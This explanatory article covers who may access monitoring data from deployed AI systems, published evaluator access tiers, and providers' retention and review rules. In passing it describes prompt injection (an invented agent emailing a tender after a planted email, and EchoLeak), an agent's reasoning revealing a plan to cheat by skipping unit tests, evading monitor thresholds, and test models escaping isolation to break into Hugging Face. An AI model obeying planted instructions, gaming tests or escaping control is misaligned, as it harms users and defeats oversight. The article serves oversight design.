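# Tiered access to monitoring data from deployed AI systems: who may see what, and on what terms

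## What monitoring data is and how access to it is divided

Monitoring data consists of the records that companies keep of what the AI systems they run do, and the alerts and measurements derived from those records. When someone asks a chatbot a question or gives a task to an AI agent (a system that acts through other software, for example by sending email or editing files), the company's servers can store the request, the response and a good deal of what the system produced in between. This data is the most direct evidence of how a model behaves in use, and many people besides its developer want to see it. It also contains private conversations, commercial secrets and details that would help an attacker.

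Tiered access is one way of handling that conflict. A developer, a contract or a law gives each client a fixed set of rights, called an access tier. A client is any person or body with access for oversight. The tier sets which data the client may see, what it may do with them, for how long, and what it may publish. The method comes from computer security, where hospitals and government offices have long had to decide which employees may open which files.

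### What a deployed system leaves behind

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines activity logs as records of "certain" inputs and outputs of an agent. Developers choose which ones to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends keeping inputs, outputs, outcomes, every use of a tool with its parameters, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, so that authorised parties can reconstruct what happened. Monitoring data falls into seven classes, which differ in what they can show and whom they can harm.

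Prompts and outputs are the text a model receives and produces. The input includes the user's words, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or the business that built the product), and any web pages, emails or documents the model reads while responding. An overseer can learn from this text what the user asked for, whether the answer was harmful, and whether a third party hid an instruction in the material the model read (prompt injection). Exposing this text harms users most directly, but it can also harm a business customer whose contracts were attached, or people who never used the system but appear in someone else's documents.

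Besides the text of conversations, monitoring data includes counts, times and account identifiers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon that all four report usage for each request in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A provider can share such figures much more freely than the conversation itself. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents run scientific workflows. The platform always collects usage figures for each user, but it collects prompt text and tool arguments only from users who opted in. It asks users to choose, with no answer preselected.

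Tool-call logs record an agent's use of other software, such as an email account, browser or database, including the parameters it supplied and the result it got back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a typical gap in these logs: they may show that a message was sent but not which request authorised the recipient, which company policy allowed it, or who could retract it. A researcher coded 63 public papers and documents about agent systems for the study. Monitoring or traces were clearly present in 37 of them, a way to undo an action in 2, and a way for a person to challenge an action in 1. Only one person did the coding, and the systems may have unpublished controls, so the counts describe what an outsider can reconstruct, not how common the controls are.

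Exposing tool-call logs mostly harms the business customer, because the logs contain its file names, account numbers and sometimes credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log, which includes the task, the intermediate reasoning, retrieved personal data and the contents of access tokens, itself becomes a high-value target for attackers.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer; it is "raw" if nobody has summarised or filtered it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into faults of the system (its training, its instructions, the code around it), circumstances of the task (a vague request, a poisoned web page) and errors of processing, such as overlooking something in the input. According to the paper, the user's prompt helps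 investigators identify only the circumstances, while reasoning text can help them identify all three kinds of cause. The paper cites an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. However, the text does not always faithfully reflect the computation behind the answer, so it can support a hypothesis about a cause but not prove it. Exposing the text poses the greatest risk to the developer, because a competitor can train its own model on the reasoning to copy the original's abilities (distillation). It also poses a risk to users, because the reasoning can repeat what they wrote.

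A monitor is a classifier or a second model that reads the system's activity and flags suspect cases. An overseer can use its scores and flags to check whether there was a warning before some harm occurred and, together with staff records, whether anybody acted on it. They also help an overseer assess the model separately from its safeguards. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that an auditor who can only query a finished product cannot study its input and output filters apart from the rest. Releasing scores mainly endangers the public, because an attacker who knows the threshold can reword a request until it scores just below it. A user whom the monitor flagged by mistake would also rather keep that private.

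Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes a text. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With conversations alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model seems not to pander. If a classifier reading the activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to users' politics. The developer carries most of the risk of sharing activations, since some internal values help outsiders reconstruct the model. Ansari describes a related signal that providers already generate. Mixture-of-experts models send each request through a few of many sub-networks, and the routing pattern could help sort requests into kinds such as code-writing or factual recall. None of the providers in Ansari's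 survey exposes this pattern to callers.

Incident records are compiled after something goes wrong. They include a report of what happened, a timeline, an analysis of the causes and the changes that followed. They show what a developer knew, when it knew it and what it fixed. Releasing them can expose the developer to liability, embarrass a customer who is identifiable from them, and endanger the public if they describe a weakness that can still be exploited. Public databases of AI incidents contain little of this information. Ezell and colleagues observe that these databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, which leave out the activity logs.

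*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging from audit. Logging records whatever events the programmer chose to record and mainly helps with debugging, while audit produces structured evidence for someone who must later judge what the system did and under whose authority. By the paper's standard, an auditor who has only part of the evidence should still be able to put bounds on what the system did. This is a demanding standard for tiered access, because nearly everyone given access has only part of the evidence.

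Retention periods also limit access, because an investigator with the right to read records may arrive after they have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ansari's 2026 survey gives 30 days for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs and 90 days for Google's standard tier. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the provider stores no content unless the law requires it.

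### Who wants to look, and why

The developer's safety staff have the most urgent need, which is to find out whether the model is doing harm or helping someone who means harm, and how to stop it. A business customer wants to know what the agent did with the company's data and accounts. Outside evaluators test whether the developer's safety claims are true. An academic researcher usually looks for patterns across many uses and has little need to identify anyone. A regulator must decide whether a company met its legal duties. A court must establish who did what in one particular dispute. Members of the public mostly want to know whether the system is safe enough to use and whether anyone competent and independent has checked.

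*When Agents Act Unwatched* draws attention to an easily overlooked group, people whose bookings, accounts or files were changed by an agent they never used. They may have no access to the agent's interface or trace, and without notice they cannot find out where to complain. The paper proposes keeping one common record of each action and deriving separate views from it for separate purposes. All the views would share the same identifier so that a later explanation cannot diverge from the recorded event.

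*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes similar tiers of access to audit findings. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version.

### The six parts of an access right

An access right specifies the client, the class of data, the permitted operation, the purpose, the duration, and what the client may pass on. For example, a right might allow an outside evaluator to search tool-call logs, with names removed, for four weeks to test whether an agent asks for confirmation before it spends money. The evaluator could publish counts but no extracts.

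What a client may do with the data deserves more attention than it gets. Reading a record shows the client everything in it. Searching lets the client find cases that nobody has pointed out, but it also opens many people's records at once. A query can return a single number without showing the underlying text. Running an experiment, by feeding the system new or altered inputs, lets the client test a cause that could only be suspected from existing logs. Exporting a copy is the hardest to reverse because the developer cannot recall the file, even by closing the client's account.

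European law imposes several of these limits on anyone who handles personal data. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires them to collect data for a specified purpose (purpose limitation), use no more data than that purpose needs (data minimisation), and keep it in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs (storage limitation). The European Commission advises using anonymous data where possible. These principles protect only personal data. A trade secret or a description of how to evade a monitor may contain none, so a developer has to protect it by contract or some other rule.

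### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Two standard methods let a computer enforce such rights. Under role-based access control, an administrator assigns privileges to roles and people to those roles, instead of keeping a separate list for every person and file. A developer might have an "abuse reviewer" role with the right to read flagged conversations, and anyone who joins the review team would receive the role and its privileges. *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn with formalising the model in 1992.

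Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying a rule to attributes of the person, the record and the requested action, and sometimes to circumstances such as the time. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC* gives the example of a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the medical records of heart patients. Nobody has to name the nurses in advance. NIST calls this accommodating the external user and counts it among the method's main benefits. It is probably the decisive benefit for monitoring data, since many clients come from outside the developer. A rule could give any evaluator with a current contract access to records from consenting customers while an investigation is open, and end that access the day the investigation closes. However, NIST describes rule-based control as potentially easy to set up but complex to manage.

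Neither method determines how much access a client should get. The principle of least privilege sets that limit. NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry defines it as restricting users' privileges to the minimum necessary for their assigned tasks. It covers operations as well as data, so a researcher who needs a monthly total should be able to run a count but not open the conversations behind it. Data minimisation overlaps with least privilege but also applies earlier, to the decision whether to collect a record.

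A tier sets each part of the access right in advance for a whole class of client, as several published schemes for outside evaluators do. This avoids negotiating over each file, but someone has to guess what a task will require before it begins. That guess is difficult for an investigation, because its purpose is to find an unknown cause.

### Access to the model itself

Auditors describe access to the model itself, rather than to its records, with terms borrowed from software testing. In Casper and colleagues' definitions, black-box access means being able to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), activations, and the ability to train the model further.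 Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, including source code, documents, training data, deployment details, and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights, which restricts the operation while keeping the data class wide.

The boundaries between these categories of access are not firm. Brundage and colleagues count chains of thought and a sample of internal logs as grey-box access, although logs would fit at least as well with deployment details, which are outside the box. They also count training data as white-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it outside the box. Readers therefore cannot be sure what an evaluator saw when they are told only that it had "white-box access".

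*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system and see its outputs. Queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system, and an auditor can repeat them at will, which is hard to do with a firm's human hiring managers, for example. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. Queries can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of them can guarantee that there are no others, and a developer that knows the test queries can adjust the system's answers to those alone.

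Monitoring data complicates the ranking of access tiers. A client with only the weights can study what a model would do in situations the client thinks of, but it needs the logs to learn what the model did for a particular customer on a particular day. A much lower tier might include those logs.

### An invented example: the misdirected file

Consider a hypothetical engineering firm that lets an AI agent handle its email. An employee writes, "Send the bridge tender to Dana," meaning a colleague. The agent looks Dana up in the company directory, reads some recent messages, opens the confidential tender and sends it to an address outside the firm. Somebody notices the next morning.

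The episode leaves the employee's request and the agent's reply; the messages the agent read; a tool-call log with the directory search, the opened file and the sent email; a raw chain of thought; and a score of 0.31 from a monitor of outgoing mail that raises an alert at 0.60, so that no alert went out. The firm's complaint starts an incident record. Nobody stored the activations, though the developer could compute them again from the same inputs and the same version of the model. Under least privilege no client would receive them unless the staff came to suspect a fault inside the model. The rest might divide like this:

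| Client | Request, reply and messages read | Tool-call log | Raw chain of thought | Monitor score | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | Redacted; full text with a second person's approval | Full | Full, with the same approval | Full | Full; they write it |
| Business customer | Full, since the text is its own | Full | Summary | Whether an alert went out | The part on its own case |
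| Outside evaluator | Request and reply without names; no messages | Every address replaced by the word "address" | Read on site, with quoted messages and addresses removed | Score and threshold | Full, customer unnamed |
| Academic researcher | None | Count of misdirected emails across customers | None | Error rates | Published summary |
| Regulator | Relevant extracts on request | Entries for this case | Relevant extracts on request | Alert history for this case | Full |
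| Court | Items named in its order | Items named in its order | Only if the order names it | Only if the order names it | Full, under seal |
| Public | None | None | None | None | Short notice without names |

Every row is defensible. But the outside evaluator has to find out why the agent chose the wrong recipient. In the log, a directory search returns "address" and the agent then sends an email to "address". The reasoning contains the line "Dana's address is", followed by a gap. The evaluator naturally concludes that the directory lists two people called Dana and that the agent picked the wrong one, and recommends that the agent ask whenever a name is ambiguous.

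The actual cause was in the messages. The day before, a stranger had emailed the firm that Dana had a new address and that automated assistants should use it for all documents, and the agent obeyed. The evaluator's remedy would not address this, and a hundred other firms could have received the same email. The customer can find the planted line in its own mail but cannot see anyone else's. The developer's staff could search for the line across customers if their access right includes searching for that purpose.

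EchoLeak, a real vulnerability, worked in much the same way. Ezell and colleagues describe how a malicious email with hidden instructions could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. But outsiders could not tell from the public advisories whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request or had identified them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and the reasoning traces to determine which had happened, and the documentation of the defences and the later patch to judge the fix.

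In the invented case, the evaluator could learn more without reading anyone's mail. If the log replaced each address with its own consistent label, it would show that the search returned address A and the email went to address B, which would rule out the theory of the two Danas. The evaluator could then ask the developer's staff to run one yes-or-no query on whether address B appeared in any message the agent had read before it sent the file.

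## Published schemes of access levels for outside evaluators

In the invented case, somebody decided what the evaluator could see before anyone knew what had gone wrong. Between December 2025 and May 2026, four groups of researchers published schemes for deciding this in advance for whole classes of evaluators or auditors. Anthropic has also written its own tiers. Most of the published schemes grew out of testing models before release, and records from deployed systems don't fit into them very well.

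### Access Levels 1 to 3

The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) aims to define it for tests of whether a model could help someone do great harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack. The paper separates three things that people often conflate: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has.

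The information covers training data, the set-up of the deployed product, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. A developer can disclose each in more or less detail. For example, it might only confirm that its own tests did not contradict the evaluator's findings. It could also describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over the full reports with transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

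The authors combine all this into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator can query the model before release and read its chain of thought. The developer also provides versions from earlier in training and a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can switch the safety filters on and off, and receives the system prompt, an outline of the training topics, brief statements about internal tests, and performance figures for the filters. With this access, the evaluator can sample many answers to dangerous questions and use the chain of thought to tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to answer. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to reveal only obvious problems, and think it might suit a minor update. The security risk is low, but a helpful-only model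 would also help a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack.

AL2 adds log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token), control over how the model selects tokens, and the safety classifiers' responses to the evaluator's prompts. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses). With log-probabilities, an evaluator can estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, whereas a black-box tester would have to draw many samples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. But an evaluator might work out details of the model's architecture from log-probabilities, and a leaked fine-tuning dataset or method of evading the filters would help attackers.

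AL3 gives full access to activations and to gradients, which show how a small change in each internal value would alter the result. The evaluator can fine-tune towards any mathematical objective and test the classifiers separately from the model. The developer also shares its full internal test reports, the thresholds of its filters and its rules on which employees may use the model. With this access, an evaluator can search the model's internals for signs of deception or of deliberate underperformance in tests. AL3 also carries the highest risk that an evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model or, in the worst case, its weights. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers, or having the evaluator work on site, reduces that risk. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, but they considered AL2 clearly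 within reach.

The time limits are the weakest part of the scheme. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator at AL1 lacks the time to design or rerun tests, while one at AL2 has more time. Yet they set the same minimum of 20 business days for both levels, and a longer one for AL3. Even 20 days would be a large improvement on some recent practice, since outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

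Giving evaluators more access of one kind only partly makes up for restricting another. Log-probabilities can save time because they give a steadier estimate from fewer samples. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, remains very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

### AI Assurance Levels 1 to 4

Brundage and colleagues define their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, rather than by how much access the auditor has. At higher levels, the conclusion increasingly covers the whole company. The level determines how much access and time the auditor needs.

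AAL-1 offers limited assurance about one system after a few weeks or months. The auditor can query several versions, read their chains of thought, see the raw scores for possible next tokens (logits) and switch off the safety classifiers. For much of the rest, the auditor relies on the company's written statements, organisation chart and attestations about training.

An AAL-2 audit offers moderate assurance and takes months or longer. The auditor gets grey-box access to the key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company divides its computing power, and information on previous incidents. The company also shares its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and lets the auditor interview staff in several departments. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests to check that it conducted them as described. Brundage and colleagues expected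 this level to become feasible in early to mid-2026. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

An audit at either level may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. At AAL-3, which is meant to give high assurance, a lead auditor works with the company for several years and may examine any area of concern. The auditor has white-box access and detailed logs whose origin can be verified cryptographically. At AAL-4, meant to give very high assurance, verification is continuous, and the auditors understand the company's systems, hardware and governance well enough to detect active deception. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally feasible when the scheme was written.

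AAL-2 lists logs alongside grey-box access, but they count as outside-the-box material because they are records kept by the developer's servers rather than part of the model. The logs in AAL-2 also cover only training and testing, so they contain little information about customers.

Brundage and colleagues make a good case for access that continues after release. A developer can give a model a new tool, replace a safety classifier or change a monitoring threshold without changing the model itself. Any of these can make a month-old audit misleading. They therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, return after a serious incident or a new release, and use software to monitor the configuration and the behaviour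 of the public interface continuously. Auditors could detect changes to the product this way, but they would still need records of use to learn whether a change had hurt anyone.

### Two tiers inside the company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers auditors who report to a company's board. Its scheme also applies to outside evaluators, because a company can hire outsiders for some or all of this work. Professional standards entitle internal auditors to see whatever they need, but unrestricted access to model weights could be catastrophic if the weights leaked, so the paper proposes dividing auditors by role.

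Tier 1 is for generalist auditors, who assess governance and procedures. They have read-only access to governance documents, policies, and personnel and finance records through the company's ordinary systems.

Tier 2 is for technical evaluators, who assess whether the model and the systems around it keep risk under control. They can examine model weights, logs of adversarial testing, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and forensic material from security incidents. They work in a clean room, usually a remote desktop that is cut off from outside networks and connects only to approved model interfaces. The developer disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, logs everything evaluators do apart from credentials, and keeps evidence under recognised chain-of-custody standards. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, evaluators must visit a secure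 room at the developer's headquarters.

Gomez and colleagues cite the US Federal Reserve's rules on confidential supervisory information (material connected with its supervision of banks) as a precedent for tiers. These rules restrict access according to a person's role, the purpose and the sensitivity of the information. The comparison supports the idea that auditors can work with commercial secrets under graded access. It is less reassuring about who sets the rules, because a public authority wrote the Federal Reserve's, whereas an AI company would write the rules for its own auditors.

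Two tiers are also very few for a scheme based on least privilege. An auditor investigating how an attacker got past a filter needs the incident forensics but probably not the weights, and Tier 2 covers both. The authors also recommend limits on time and on the number of queries, which would reduce the exposure but would probably still leave the auditor with more access than the investigation requires. If a company refuses all technical access, they recommend that the auditor offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusions.

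### Shared names and security controls

A task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, examined outside access from a security perspective. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. They ask developers, evaluators and policymakers to agree on one set of names for access tiers, and suggest AL1 to AL3.

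They also rate each kind of access against each kind of security risk. They rate permission to alter a model's weights or safety controls as the most dangerous and ordinary querying as among the least, although a client could still use the answers to train a copy. Stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after the work ends make every other risk worse. The ratings, which they call indicative, are based on expert judgement and published cases. In one case, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

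Hurel and colleagues divide their recommended controls into three types:

| Type | Who is responsible | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developer | Watermarked outputs; secure enclaves (protected parts of a processor) and environments that block export; separated systems; interfaces limited to the task; differential privacy, which adds noise to data to protect individual entries; isolated fine-tuning; restricted access to training components; tiers by clearance or scope; tools that prevent data loss; multifactor login and hardware keys; credentials that expire automatically |
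| Procedural | Mostly developer and evaluator together | Vetting of evaluators; security training; need-to-know approval; review of sessions and query patterns; rules for storing transcripts; limited testing periods; agreed procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities and handling unexpected discoveries; monitoring for anomalies; checks that access has ended |
| Contractual | Developer and evaluator together | Protection of intellectual property; a ban on collecting outputs for distillation; destruction of data; deadlines for telling the developer about dangerous capabilities; notice of incidents and breaches; a security assessment before access begins; expiry clauses; legal protection for good-faith research |

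Nearly all of these protect the developer. The main exception is legal protection for research, without which an evaluator might be sued for reporting an embarrassing flaw.

### A minimum standard, and what evaluators do with the material

The AEF-1 standard (Conrad Stosz and colleagues, 2025), from the recently founded AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations instead of tiers of access. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics under test. Where relevant, the evaluator should also get the system prompt, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities. If users can fine-tune the model, the evaluator should be able to as well.

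This rule is attractive because access depends on the question being evaluated. If the question concerned a deployed agent's mistakes, "sufficient" access would presumably include the agent's logs. But the developer and the evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient, and Charnock and colleagues object that the standard does not specify when each method of access is necessary.

Developers also have to consider what happens to material once an evaluator has it. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported that as of February 2026 it sorted information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model could send it prompts or read its answers. They referred to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knew which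 model it was. They also worked in a secret copy of METR's code that other staff could not open.

Much of the policy deals with accidental disclosure. METR warns its staff about calendar entries that show on displays outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public forecasting sites when they may have inside knowledge. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a particular model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it can access. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a record of slips and near-misses.

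METR also requires a strong form of login, limits most services to approved devices and checks authorisation for every request to a model. Software monitors for compromised accounts and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning an outside auditor examined the design of its controls at a single date. This is weaker evidence than a test of how the controls worked over several months. The other details here are METR's own account.

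In practice, then, a developer that gives METR access gives it to a few named people. This reduces the risk, raised by Charnock and colleagues, that evaluators who review several companies will inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. It does not remove the risk, because the same researcher may work on a rival's model next.

### How far the schemes cover deployed systems

The four schemes offer an evaluator the following:

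| Scheme and level | Main access | Time | Evidence about deployed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues, AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions without safeguards | At least 20 business days | Performance figures for safety filters |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning | At least 20 business days | Filter responses, but to the evaluator's own prompts |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Filter thresholds |
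| Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 | Queries, chain of thought, logits, company statements | Weeks to a few months | None listed |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, training and testing logs, interviews | Months at least | Past incidents; some continuous monitoring |
| AAL-3 | White-box access, detailed logs, any area of concern | Several years | More extensive continuous monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Continuous | Continuous verification |
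| Gomez and colleagues, Tier 1 | Governance, personnel and finance records | Depends on the audit | None listed |
| Tier 2 | Weights, test logs and evaluations, in a clean room | Limited period | Forensics from security incidents |
| Hurel and colleagues | AL1 to AL3, with some items at different levels | Limited period | No separate category |

None of the three Access Levels includes real users' conversations or tool calls. In the case of the misdirected bridge tender, an evaluator with AL3 could inspect every activation in the model that sent the file, and retrain it at will, but would have no right to see the log of the email. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have shared some monitor data, giving British and American government evaluators classifier scores and details of known vulnerabilities, but did so to help them attack the safeguards in tests.

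Hurel and colleagues say that their framework covers models before and after deployment. But their types of access include training data, evaluation data and computing hardware, and not records of use. Their risk categories also omit harm to a user whose conversation an evaluator reads or leaks. The nearest category, accidental exposure, concerns information about the model. Anyone who applied the framework to conversation logs would have to add harm to users, which is the main risk of giving access to them.

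Gomez and colleagues come closest to addressing monitoring data in their list of evidence for auditors. For a deployed system, the list includes query content, access patterns, security events and incident reports. They suggest that an auditor examine attacks the system detected and blocked, to see what the attackers tried and how well the controls worked. They also give a hypothetical audit finding in which the company had deleted key data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated. The proposed remedy is to keep flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days.

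Under their general rule for technical information, query logs would go into the clean room. An auditor could not take the logs away but could still read every name and personal disclosure in them. A clean room therefore protects the company's secrets better than it protects users' privacy, which depends on removing or masking text before the auditor sees the logs.

### Fixed tiers or access by question

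The main argument for fixed tiers is that they make evaluations easier to compare. Suppose two evaluators each report that they found no dangerous ability in a model, but one had a week of queries and the other had months of access to its internals. If both reports used shared labels for access levels, readers would know to give them different weight. Readers could also easily see when a developer offered less access than its rivals. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to save some of the staff time that companies spend negotiating terms. Security should also improve, since a developer can build and test the controls for a tier once instead of improvising for each evaluator.

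So far, papers have not used the labels consistently. Hurel and colleagues adopted the names AL1 to AL3 within four months of the names being published, but they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" therefore may or may not have read the model's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues include logits in black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues include them in grey-box access, although the two papers share two authors. These are early problems that a standards body could fix.

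A single ladder of access levels assumes that an evaluator who needs more of one kind of material needs more of every kind, and this is harder to fix. An evaluator checking whether deployed agents ask before they spend money needs thousands of tool-call logs but no gradients. One looking for a backdoor needs the model's internals and perhaps no customer records. A single ladder gives both evaluators material they don't need, contrary to least privilege, and may still leave out material they do need. Charnock and colleagues accept part of this, and describe their taxonomy as a menu from which companies can choose different levels for different purposes. But once a developer has mixed the levels, readers can't tell from the label alone what the evaluator saw, so the evaluator has to list the exceptions.

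Auditors also need to be free to adjust their scope when problems emerge, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. In their scheme, AAL-3 includes the authority to examine any area of concern. That authority would have helped the evaluator of the misdirected file more than a higher starting tier. The evaluator needed the answer to one more query, and a fixed list of permitted data does not establish who can approve it.

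## User conversations: who may read them and what aggregates show

The provider of an AI system decides in advance who can approve queries of most user conversations. Its terms of service set how long it stores the text and when its staff may read it.

### How long providers keep conversations

Retention periods depend as much on the type of account as on the company. Businesses usually reach a model through an API, an interface that connects their software to the provider's servers. According to its API documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier results. It usually keeps these logs for up to 30 days, but may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

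Consumers get different terms. Anthropic promises to remove deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for its individual plans. In October 2025, Anthropic said it would store chats for up to five years if users let it train models on them.

| Provider and service | Usual storage of content | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer for legal or safety reasons; no content in the logs for approved customers |
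| Anthropic, individual plans | As long as reasonably necessary; up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Up to five years if the user allows training |
| Anthropic, general default in 2025 | 30 days | Up to two years after a policy violation |
| Anthropic, Mythos-class models | 30 days on every platform | Applies even to customers used to zero retention |
| Google, standard tier | 90 days | The figure covers this tier only |

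The Google figure comes from Ansari, and Anthropic's 2025 default comes from Ezell and colleagues. If the engineering firm in the invented example had noticed its misdirected tender after six weeks, a log kept for 30 days would be gone, but one kept for 90 days would still show what the agent had read.

Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep nothing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not retain prompts or responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. The promise does not cover some API features, which keep content until the customer deletes it. Prompt caching, which saves a model's intermediate calculations for reuse, can leave encrypted data on a server for up to 24 hours. If the model calls another company's tool, that company keeps what it receives under its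 own rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that the option excludes people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

### Who may read a stored conversation

A provider can store a conversation without letting its staff read it. OpenAI's documentation separates storage from staff access for customers already approved for zero retention. After giving such a customer written notice, the company can declare a particular model ineligible for that approval and apply other terms. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, staff may read only content that a classifier has flagged as a possible breach of OpenAI's policies or the customer's agreement. OpenAI may impose Safety Retention only if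 it judges this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk.

If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review under every arrangement, including zero retention, because it has a legal duty to report such material.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has applied stricter terms to its most capable models, the Mythos class. It keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days, wherever customers use them. Its notice, which TechFeed reposted as *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, requires "limited data retention and review" for safety work, so these customers accept that some of their data may be read as well as stored.

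Business customers may also be able to read their users' conversations. In *Data Retention and Conversation Storage Practices*, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, says OpenAI's terms give administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise control over how the service manages and deletes conversations. It says employees with enterprise accounts no longer have sole control over who sees their conversations or whether to delete them. An employer can therefore keep an audit trail that its staff can't erase.

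When a customer has zero retention, the customer's own log may be the only one that contains any text, so what anyone can learn later depends on the quality of that log. If the engineering firm's software had recorded the outgoing email but not the messages the agent read beforehand, nobody could have found the planted instruction from the log.

### How much of its deployment OpenAI monitors

A provider can also use software to scan conversations that no employee opens. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how widely the company does this. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal use that involves tools. It extended this monitoring after July 2026, when models under test escaped their isolation and broke into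 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

After releasing a model publicly, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users who are attempting cyberattacks, seeking help with biological weapons or copying the model through distillation. The agents and reviewers also look for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter checking one request at a time can't do.

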